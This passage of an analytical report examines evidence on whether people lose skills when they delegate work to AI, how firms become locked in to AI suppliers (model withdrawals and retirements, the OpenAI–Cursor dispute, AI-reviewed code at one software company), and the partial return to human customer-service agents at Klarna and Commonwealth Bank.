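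The results with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had any AI, although the difference is not statistically significant after adjustment. If the doctors had only become careless on days without the tool, they should have done at least as well with it as they did before. Either the tool helped very little or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI, because they compared it with doctors whose unaided work had already deteriorated.

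The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so any growths the doctors missed were probably less dangerous ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study and called the result an early signal.

A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a similar tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the less experienced doctors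 did about as well after AI as before it.

This is some evidence against a large, lasting loss, but the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish fall. The tool also made no clear difference to their results while they had it, so they may have paid it little attention, and people are unlikely to lose a skill by using a tool they ignore. The less experienced doctors had been in the study for about two years by the final phase and might have improved over that time if they had not used AI, so an unchanged rate could hide slower learning. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the tool was gone.

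Both studies could be right. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish decline may have been a temporary dip in attention that would have ended once the doctors stopped using AI. Budzyń and colleagues did not test the doctors after a period without AI, so it is not known whether the decline was temporary.

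### Learning a programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a skill that people had not yet acquired. They paid 52 programmers $150 each to complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

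The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations, so the average AI user scored below roughly three-quarters of the other group. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI users were not significantly faster on average, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

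The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the median AI user ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think that people learned by fixing their own errors. This is plausible because several of the errors required them to understand how Trio works.

They also watched recordings of the AI users and sorted 24 of them by how they had used the chatbot.

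| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

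The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. This suggests that AI does not harm people who use it to understand the work, but Shen and Tamkin did not assign anyone to a particular way of using it. Better programmers may ask better questions, and they might have scored well above 69% without AI.

The experiment is good evidence that delegating a task can stop people from learning how to do it, but it does not show that anybody lost a skill. Anthropic, which supported the research through its fellowship programme, notes that the quiz covered concepts the participants had used a few minutes before. An AI user who later needed Trio at work might catch up in an afternoon, but a beginner who delegated every new task for three years would have much more to learn. Shen and Tamkin expect more harm from newer coding agents, which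 require less human participation than a chatbot.

### Giving up on fractions

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants solved fraction problems in two of the trials and answered reading-comprehension questions in the third. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get the solution by typing "answer?", while the control group worked alone. Liu and colleagues then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

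| Trial | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group / control) | Effect size | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet that threshold by copying the chatbot's answers. The exclusions removed about a quarter of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. In the second trial, everyone took a short test without AI at the start, which made the groups comparable, and the effect was less than half as large. Its estimate of 0.20 standard deviations is the better one for fractions.

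Participants are unlikely to have forgotten how to multiply fractions in a session of about 13 minutes. The control group had just worked on a dozen similar problems without help, and people get better at fractions with practice. The AI group had missed much of that practice, and some of its members had apparently stopped trying. In each trial, the groups' skip rates differed by about half as much as their solve rates. So if everyone who skipped a problem could have solved it, unwillingness would explain about half of the effect, and wrong answers would explain the rest.

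In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who said they had asked for hints and 89% for people who said they had not used the AI. The non-users had practised under almost the same conditions as the control group but scored 12 points higher, so they must have been more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the short opening test found no significant difference. Differences in ability or motivation probably also explain some of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

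Liu and colleagues describe a mechanism that would make dependence self-reinforcing. Once people are used to getting an answer in seconds, doing the work themselves feels harder, so they delegate more, and their own work then feels harder still. Liu and colleagues present their results as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, but this overstates what they found, because they never gave participants the choice of using AI again after the final problems. A test of the mechanism would offer that choice and measure whether earlier users chose AI more often than the control group.

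*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) comes a little closer to testing whether dependence reinforces itself. Participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with help available on request, then without it again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Cheaper AI could therefore lead people to practise less. But the experiment again ended too early to test whether doing worse makes people ask for more help.

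### When practice with AI helps

AI can also leave people better at working alone, or at least no worse. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned to program, some with Codex, an early code generator. The code of those using Codex was correct 1.8 times as often as the others'. When they lost access to it, they did as well as the others, and a week later they did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. They had to modify the code by hand after each task, which may be why they learned as much as the others.

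In *Learning not cheating*, a 2025 study by Lira and colleagues, adults who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote better letters unaided than those who had practised without it, despite having made less effort. This is probably because the tool showed them good examples. A cover letter is short and has a standard form, so people can learn a lot from one good example. They would probably learn less from an example of finding a fault in a large program.

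The design of the tool can matter as much as the task. Bastani and colleagues gave some high school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. On a later exam without AI, students who had used an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of this harm.

In other experiments, AI improved people's work only while they had it. According to Shen and Tamkin, Wu and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance reviews and welcome emails but not the work they did alone afterwards. Wiles and colleagues found the same for consultants doing data science and called AI an "exoskeleton". A firm that withdrew AI from these people would lose the improvement, but they would not necessarily be worse at their jobs than before they had it, so C(t) need not have risen.

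People who want to become experts may benefit more from using AI than others do. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. This relationship did not appear among users linked to the two main international student contests, where organisers forbid AI. Among newer competitors who reached the university contest, those whose practice shifted further towards AI tended to perform better when they couldn't use it.

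*When the Scaffold Stays On* favours selection as the explanation, meaning that anyone who uses AI as a substitute for practice fails to qualify, so the contestants who remain are those who learned from it. The study can't prove this, because nobody was assigned to practise with AI. But it suggests that employers could take the fairly cheap precaution of testing people without AI before promoting them.

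### Four days without a chatbot

These experiments all measure skill on small tasks, but a firm that loses access to AI, for example because its supplier cuts it off, still has to do its ordinary work. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked heavy users in South Korea to give up language models for four working days and keep a diary.

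Some participants put tasks off until they could use a chatbot again. Others accepted lower standards; one graduate student, for example, stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Participants had forgotten how long tasks took without a chatbot, and one had to work overtime or rearrange her schedule. They found web searches hard work because they had to think of the right keywords.

Several participants were reluctant to ask other people for help. One feared being seen as a "finger princess", Korean slang for someone who asks questions she could easily look up. But some who did ask found people more helpful than the chatbot. When a firm goes back to human work, colleagues who have stopped asking each other questions have to start again, which is a separate problem from any loss of individual skill.

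The diaries contain several different problems. A junior developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug", and blamed his habit of copying code back and forth without understanding it. He may have lost the skill or never had it. An undergraduate had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT, so she had clearly never developed the skill, and she also had little wish to learn. The graduate student with the unpolished emails could presumably have improved them but did not think it was worth the time.

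Participants also found advantages in working without AI. They understood their work better, felt it was their own, and thought harder about which tasks mattered. Oh and colleagues therefore see the disruption mainly as a sign that people had reorganised their work around AI, not that they had become less capable.

The study had only ten participants, six of them students, and Oh and colleagues chose them because they were dependent on language models, so it provides little evidence of how common such problems are. It also lasted only four days. People can postpone difficult work for that long but not for a year, so the study may understate the problems they would have if they gave up AI permanently. But it also can't show how quickly they would adapt, because people who know they will have their chatbot back next week have no reason to relearn anything.

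### Developers who would not work by hand

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some programmers would not give up AI even for part of their work. In its first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a larger trial that August. In February 2026, it explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why it no longer trusted the method.

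Developers in the trial submit tasks they intend to do, and METR randomly decides whether they may use AI for each one. By late 2025, some developers would not take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

The trial therefore underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others, saving 25% overall. If she submits only the five that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving. In METR's data, AI reduced the time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both margins of error include zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger.

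The programmers' refusal to work by hand doesn't show that they were unable to. They were experienced, many had written code for years without AI, and METR had cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Someone who can finish a task in one hour with a tool has good reason not to spend two hours on it. On the re-entry test, this looks like a negative G.

The developers' reluctance to work without AI seems to have grown between early 2025 and early 2026, as we would expect if dependence were self-reinforcing. But the tools also improved a great deal in that time, which could explain the change. METR did not test whether the developers had become slower or less accurate without AI. Timing the same people on similar tasks without AI in both trials could have begun to separate the effect of fading skill from that of better tools, at least for the tasks they were willing to submit.

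### Outages and Italy's ban

When AI fails unexpectedly, nobody can hold tasks back in advance. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents who had software that suggested replies. The software raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. During unexpected outages, agents who had been using it still handled conversations faster than they had before they got it. The improvement was greater among agents who had used it for longer and among those who had followed its suggestions closely.

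This result is the best evidence that people can learn from AI at work. The suggestions were based on how the most successful agents handled customers, so a newcomer saw hundreds of examples of good replies. She still had to read each message and decide what to send. If the software had answered customers by itself, she would have had much less chance to learn. The result supports the idea that AI assistance can reduce C(t), but it doesn't extend to work that people hand over completely.

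Outages are also short. Agents who remember useful phrases for an afternoon may forget them within a year, and they might have gone back to their old habits if the software had never returned.

A longer interruption occurred in Italy. The country's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until April 28. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy on the code-sharing site GitHub with those elsewhere in Europe. In their first analysis, of over 8,000 users, Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around the block, so part of the recovery may have come from regaining access to ChatGPT rather than from learning to manage without it.

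Their later analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers over 36,000 users. Less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Because the two analyses differ despite sharing the same event and researchers, the drop of a half is weak evidence. ChatGPT was also only four months old when the ban began, so hardly anyone could have lost a skill to it, and firms had not yet rebuilt their work around it. A month-long ban in 2026 would provide much better evidence about dependence, though it would probably also be far more disruptive.

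### How long the effects last

None of these studies found a loss of skill and then followed people until they recovered. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days. Shen and Tamkin's experiment took at most 75 minutes. In a longer experiment by Barcaui (2025), undergraduates who had studied with ChatGPT remembered less than their classmates in a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group had probably learned less in the first place, so this is better evidence that the effects of poor initial learning persist than that an existing skill fades.

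Jolakoski and colleagues describe a study in which Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 adults write essays in three sessions over four months. Those who wrote with a language model were worse at quoting their own essays and showed weaker connections between brain regions while writing. Only 18 returned for a fourth session, in which they switched methods. The brain recordings show how hard people were working at the time and don't establish that writing with AI permanently changed their brains.

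The longest studies are observational or concern colonoscopy. The Norwegian trial ran from 2021 to 2025, and a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after their clinic adopted it. But the doctors also gained experience over those three years, which could have offset a loss of skill. Neither study has a parallel group of doctors who never used AI, so we don't know how good these doctors would have become without it.

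That leaves a gap between two kinds of data, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls the stock–formation gap. Controlled experiments can measure whether people are learning, but only in small groups over short periods. AI companies' usage records cover millions of people, but they show how people use the skills they already have, not whether they are gaining new ones. Testing for the ratchet would require data from inside firms. An employer could give the same test, without AI, every six months to staff who delegate a lot and staff who delegate little, preferably after randomly assigning them to those groups.

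Such a study will become harder to run as more people get used to AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. They solved the problem by switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens, which is feasible for an hour but hardly for several years. If researchers want a comparison group of experienced people who still work without AI, they will have to recruit it soon.

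## Redesigned workflows, supplier lock-in and the cost of going back

Lost skill is only one reason a firm may find it hard to go back to working without a language model. Even if its staff could still do everything by hand, the firm may have connected its databases to a model, rewritten its procedures and moved people to other jobs. Undoing these changes takes time and money. If it takes too much of either, the firm is locked in, meaning it keeps a supplier or a way of working it would otherwise leave.

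Consider an invented insurer that uses a language model to write to claimants.

| What the insurer gives up | What it has to redo | Time needed (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Adapt the prompts (the model's instructions) and settings, and test the new model on 200 old letters | 1 week |
| The tools around the model | Reconnect the claims database, decide again what the software may read and change, and rebuild the automatic steps | 2 months |
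| AI altogether | Recruit and train 12 letter writers, write procedures for them and appoint someone to check their work | 1 year |

Only the last row describes a return to human work, so only its cost belongs in C(t). The insurer could switch models repeatedly even if none of its employees could write a letter.

People often claim that firms can easily replace a model but not a workflow built around AI. If they are right, competition between suppliers will protect firms from high prices but won't make it easier to return the work to people.

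### How far firms have redesigned their work

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling up AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task by themselves. That was up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%.

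Companies can use agents without becoming a new kind of organisation. McKinsey also asked whether companies had "fundamentally redesigned" workflows because of AI. It classed 92 respondents as "high performers" because they called AI's value significant and credited it with at least 5% of operating profit. Nearly three-quarters of them said yes, up from 55% of high performers in 2025, compared with only a quarter of other AI users. Across both groups, about 28% of organisations that use AI had redesigned workflows, so most have probably not reached the stage at which going back would mean rebuilding a department.

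Respondents decided for themselves what counted as fundamental redesign, so a company that changed its approval forms may have given the same answer as one that closed an office. McKinsey also sells advice on redesigning companies, so it has an interest in linking redesign with profit. Profit may also partly explain the redesign, since companies that already profit from AI can more easily afford to reorganise.

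Thirty-seven percent of respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier, yet 60% expect their organisation to spend more on AI next year. Lock-in could explain why firms keep spending without a measured return, but so could hope of future returns, or the feeling of being more productive, which 80% of respondents reported. The survey included no question about the cost of stopping.

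The survey suggests that most firms still have people who could take the work back. Only 14% of respondents said AI had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, though 32% in the previous survey had expected it to.

Thirty-two percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product because it could build one with AI coding tools. Building its own program frees a firm from a software supplier, but somebody has to maintain the program. If no employee understands how it works, the firm depends on its coding agent instead.

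### A company where AI writes most of the code

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at an unnamed mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. These are proposed code changes that the company has accepted, normally after colleagues review them.

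The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers made an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused the whole increase. He et al. compared each developer only with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had raised output by 46% at April's level of use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with further use. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

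By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. AI reviewed 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%. The share reviewed by a human colleague fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

Combining these figures gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to receive.

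| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A colleague commented | 39 | 65 |
| A colleague approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No colleague reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the amount of code grew much faster than their capacity to review it. The number of changes that no colleague reviewed rose ninefold.

At this company, delegating one task to AI seems to have led to delegating another. AI wrote more code than people could check, so the company used AI to check it. The hiring statistics could not show delegation spreading in this way. However, the evidence comes from only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and already used some automated review, so it might have expanded that review anyway.

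Quality did not fall suddenly. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. Studies also disagree about how much extra review work AI-written code creates. He et al. found that AI-written code took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance but went through no more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds.

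People who mostly approve AI's work may also become worse at judging it. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong with AI agents at work. About a fifth involved workers losing skills or the ability to oversee the agents. Workers found a sample of the scenarios plausible, but imagined cases can't be used to estimate how often such losses happen.

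### When a supplier withdraws a model

Customers find out how easily they can switch when a supplier takes a model away. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, on June 9, 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the company received a US government order to stop foreign nationals from using the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to disable the model for every customer to comply. AI Central's *Grounded* reported that by 9:59 pm, requests to Fable 5 were returning errors that directed users to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

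Customers therefore had less than five hours to prepare, even if they knew about the order as soon as it arrived. The suspension also affected firms that bought the model through intermediaries such as Vercel, which offers several suppliers' models through one service. Vercel withdrew Fable 5 and did not know whether it would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

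Switching was probably easy for most of them. *Claude Fable 5 went offline in 72 hours* (2026), a guide for developers, recommended Opus 4.8 and expected comparable results in most cases, because Fable 5 already passed some sensitive requests to that model. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, put the suspension at 19 days and warned that new safeguards and access changes meant businesses could not simply carry on as before.

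The episode is a weak test of lock-in because few firms could have rebuilt their work around a three-day-old model. There are also no figures for how many customers switched or how long they took. If the government had suspended Opus 4.8 as well, customers would have had a much harder time.

Planned model retirements are a more routine test. In June 2026, OpenAI gave developers six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, o3 and several related models on December 11, about 16 months after GPT-5 became available. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that most programs need only a new model name, but that OpenAI will not redirect requests automatically. Some settings have also changed, so programs that set reasoning effort to "minimal", for example, need a different value.

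Firms that fine-tuned one of these models, by training it further on their own examples, have more to redo because their customised versions stop working on the same day. They can reuse the examples, but they have to train and test a new version.

A forced switch can also change the bill. Suppose a firm sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens a month and receives 100 million back (tokens are the pieces of text suppliers charge for). At the prices TecAdmin lists, it pays $450. OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, would cost $1,500, while a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, would cost $150. Switching to Luna would save the firm money, but it would first have to test whether Luna is good enough.

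### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing code with AI models from several suppliers. After SpaceX bought it in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models, because it did not trust a company run by Elon Musk to respect its terms. OpenAI proposed November 12 as the cutoff, which gave users 76 days' notice.

*OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (Tom's Guide, 2026) describes several ways for users to keep working. They could install OpenAI's own coding extension in Cursor, choose another supplier's model, or pay OpenAI directly and connect their account to Cursor. The last option would restore chat but not autocomplete, background agents or automations. A developer who used only chat could therefore keep the same model with little effort, but a team that had built its routine around background agents would have to rebuild it, even though OpenAI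 still sold the model. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that project rules, tests and stored memory can also tie developers to one supplier or platform.

Few Cursor users seem to have relied on OpenAI's models. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said they handled about 5% of user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), though he had a reason to play down the problem. Users also had an alternative, since Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

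The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on November 12 and announced a new agreement on December 2 that keeps its models in the product, now called Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models. The episode therefore can't show how fast users would have switched.

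OpenAI's change of mind suggests that suppliers can depend on their customers too. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a French report, relays speculation that OpenAI did not want to lose Cursor, a popular coding tool, while trying to raise revenue before going public. OpenAI has not explained its decision. Cursor also had far more bargaining power than a small firm that uses OpenAI's models to sort invoices.

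### What weakens lock-in

The price of a given amount of AI has fallen, but McKinsey's Michael Chui says that companies' token use has risen faster. At the company studied by He et al., monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold.

Some firms have responded by rationing AI. TechSpot reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months and then capped monthly spending per employee. Its chief operating officer admitted that it was hard to link the spending to measurable improvements. In McKinsey's survey, one in five respondents said operating costs were limiting their organisation's use of AI. These firms can evidently use less AI than they would like. But if a cap leaves most of the delegated work with AI, it does not show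 whether people could take that work back.

Open-weight models offer more protection against suppliers because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, where the developer cannot switch them off. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that Cursor has told US congressional committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risks. The committees' report says that Chinese models perform almost as well as the leading ones and that it found no American open model that matches them on price and performance. It also recommends banning Chinese models from federal systems and contracts. A firm that depends on government work might then have to give up a model it could still run.

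The European Union's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to leave some suppliers. Cloud providers can demand no more than two months' notice from departing customers. As adopted, the act also requires providers to help customers move their data and bans switching charges from January 12, 2027. Legislators wrote these rules for cloud computing in general, so it is less clear how they apply to a firm that only buys access to a language model. The insurer could use them to retrieve its records, but it would still have to adapt its prompts, rebuild its connections and find letter writers.

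Most of these forces weaken a supplier's hold on a firm without bringing any work back to people, and some may make firms more dependent on AI. In the earlier fallback example, it was worth paying to keep a worker involved only if the chance of an AI failure exceeded 12.5%. If adding a second supplier cuts that chance from 15% to 3%, the firm no longer has a financial reason to keep the worker as a backup. The firm is then safer against an ordinary failure, but without the worker it is worse off if a government order or a security problem stops both suppliers at once.

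Cheaper AI has a similar effect, because it lowers G, the gain from going back.

### The re-entry test at one company

He and colleagues' study of one company gives some support to the claim that models are easier to replace than workflows. The company's developers were using Cursor by February 2025 and Claude Code by July. After the company dropped Cursor in February 2026, its output continued to rise and AI still wrote most of the code.

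The company switched tools under good conditions, though, with about seven months of overlap and no limit on spending. The models may not have changed, because Cursor also offers Claude and the company's logs don't record which model each developer used. The company also didn't try to return to human work, so the survival of the AI workflow doesn't show that it would be hard to undo.

Suppose the company has 500 developers who each cost $150,000 a year, and AI raises their output by 46%. Without AI, the company would need 230 more developers to produce the same amount, at a cost of $34.5 million a year. It would save about $5.1 million on Claude Code at April's rate. G would be about minus $29 million, so the company would have no reason to go back.

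That calculation assumes the company needs all the extra code. If the extra code is worthless, the company would not have to replace it and would save $5.1 million a year by stopping. He and colleagues measured how much code the developers produced but not its value, so G could be positive or negative.

A more realistic step would be to let AI keep writing code but have people review it again. For human reviewers to comment on 39% of pull requests, as they used to, they would have to comment on 121 for every 100 the company once received, instead of the 65 they comment on now. That is almost twice as much work, and the changes are also longer than before. The extra wages would lower G.

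The one-off cost, C(t), would include hiring the reviewers and teaching them code that none of their colleagues had reviewed. The teaching cost probably rises every month as AI adds more such code. The company's code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026, although people wrote some of the new lines. Developers may also have read the AI's code carefully before submitting it, which would leave less to learn, but nobody has measured this.

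The company still has many of the people it would need to work without AI. Of the 564 developers in the study's main sample, 246 were active throughout the period, so they had worked there before AI wrote most of the code. Like the support agents who coped with short outages, they have experience to draw on, but they would have to manage without AI for much longer.

A company returning to human work would probably find it easiest to start with its older code. In repositories (collections of code) created before 2022, adopting AI raised output by only about 12%, which is not statistically significant, so the company would lose little by giving up AI there. In newer repositories, the increase was 44%. The company would lose more output by giving up AI in those, and its developers would probably have more unfamiliar code to learn.

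## Customer service with and without human agents

Two large companies partly returned to human agents in customer service, whereas the software company that let AI write most of its code never tried to go back. Klarna, a Swedish firm that lets shoppers pay later, began recruiting human agents again in 2025 after a long hiring freeze. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 redundancies within weeks of announcing them. Yet it is also easiest to imagine people disappearing for good from customer service, because a company can make its agents hard to reach and then point out that few customers reach them.

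### How a slow queue could justify more automation

Suppose a company has nine agents and receives 60 calls an hour. Forty are simple and take five minutes each, and 20 are difficult and take 14 minutes each. That makes 480 minutes of work an hour, and the nine agents have 540 minutes available. The company then installs a bot that handles all the simple calls. Since the bot has taken two-thirds of the calls, a manager cuts two-thirds of the agents. But the difficult calls still need 280 minutes of work an hour, and the three remaining agents have only 180, so the queue grows by about seven callers an hour.

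Human agents now look worse than the bot in the company's figures. The bot finishes a call in a couple of minutes, while an agent takes 14 minutes after a long wait. Some callers give up on the queue and try the bot, so demand for agents seems to fall. It seems to fall further if the company also moves its phone number to a page that few customers find. A manager who doesn't ask what produced these figures will see good reason to automate the difficult calls too.

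This loop would be a ratchet, but the evidence for its steps is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A bot answers first | Documented at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank |
| The company hides its phone number | Inferred |
| Human agents leave | Documented at Klarna and Salesforce |
| The human queue slows down | Partly documented: Commonwealth Bank staff reported rising calls and overtime |
| The slow queue justifies more automation | Inferred |

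Many customers have failed to find a company's phone number, but that doesn't show that companies hide numbers to push people towards AI. The last step matters most, and neither reversal supports it. Commonwealth Bank kept its staff when it struggled to handle its customer queue.

### Klarna

Klarna froze hiring for everyone except engineers in December 2023, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. The company had made steep losses and was cutting costs before a planned stock-market listing. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig".

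On February 27, 2024, Klarna reported on the first month of its customer-service assistant, built on OpenAI's technology. According to the announcement, reproduced in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot*, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and was doing as much work as 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, came back with the same problem 25% less often, and resolved their issues in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its 2024 profit by $40 million.

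These are the company's own figures. If 700 agents shared 2.3 million chats, each would handle nearly 3,300 a month, or about three minutes per chat in a 160-hour month. Agents can handle several chats at once, but the short average also suggests that many of the chats were simple. If so, comparing the assistant's speed and satisfaction scores with those of people who got the harder cases would make the assistant look better than it is, as it did in the invented company.

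Klarna did not remove the human channel. Customers could still choose a live agent when the assistant launched, as Chain Store Age reported.

In May 2025 Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. The Star's report on the interview, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), noted that Klarna had not hired for more than a year. Siemiatkowski now wanted customers to know that they could always reach a human if they wanted one. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that the company was testing what he called an "Uber-type of setup", in which agents log in and work remotely.

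The details of this change don't support the common view that AI had failed at Klarna and that humans were getting the work back. Siemiatkowski hoped the new freelance agents would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna used through outsourcing firms. Even if that plan fully succeeded, people would not necessarily handle more conversations than before. Outsource Accelerator reported that the AI assistant still handled about two-thirds of inquiries after the change, the same share as in February 2024. Klarna also told Fortune (2025) that it was still not replacing employees who left, with the freelance customer-service agents as the exception.

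Klarna restored its investment in human service without taking back most of what it had delegated. In terms of the re-entry test, it seems to have judged that G, the gain from using people, was positive for some conversations and negative for the rest. Its re-entry cost was also low because a third of the chats had never gone to the assistant, so thousands of people were still doing the job, and presumably somebody was still training and supervising them. The case shows that a firm can expand a human service it has kept running, but re-entry would be harder for a firm that had closed its service entirely.

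### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reported that a new voice bot on the bank's customer inquiry line was to replace 45 of them. According to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025), a spokesman said the bank was automating simple queries and that its investment in AI made it easier and faster for customers to get help.

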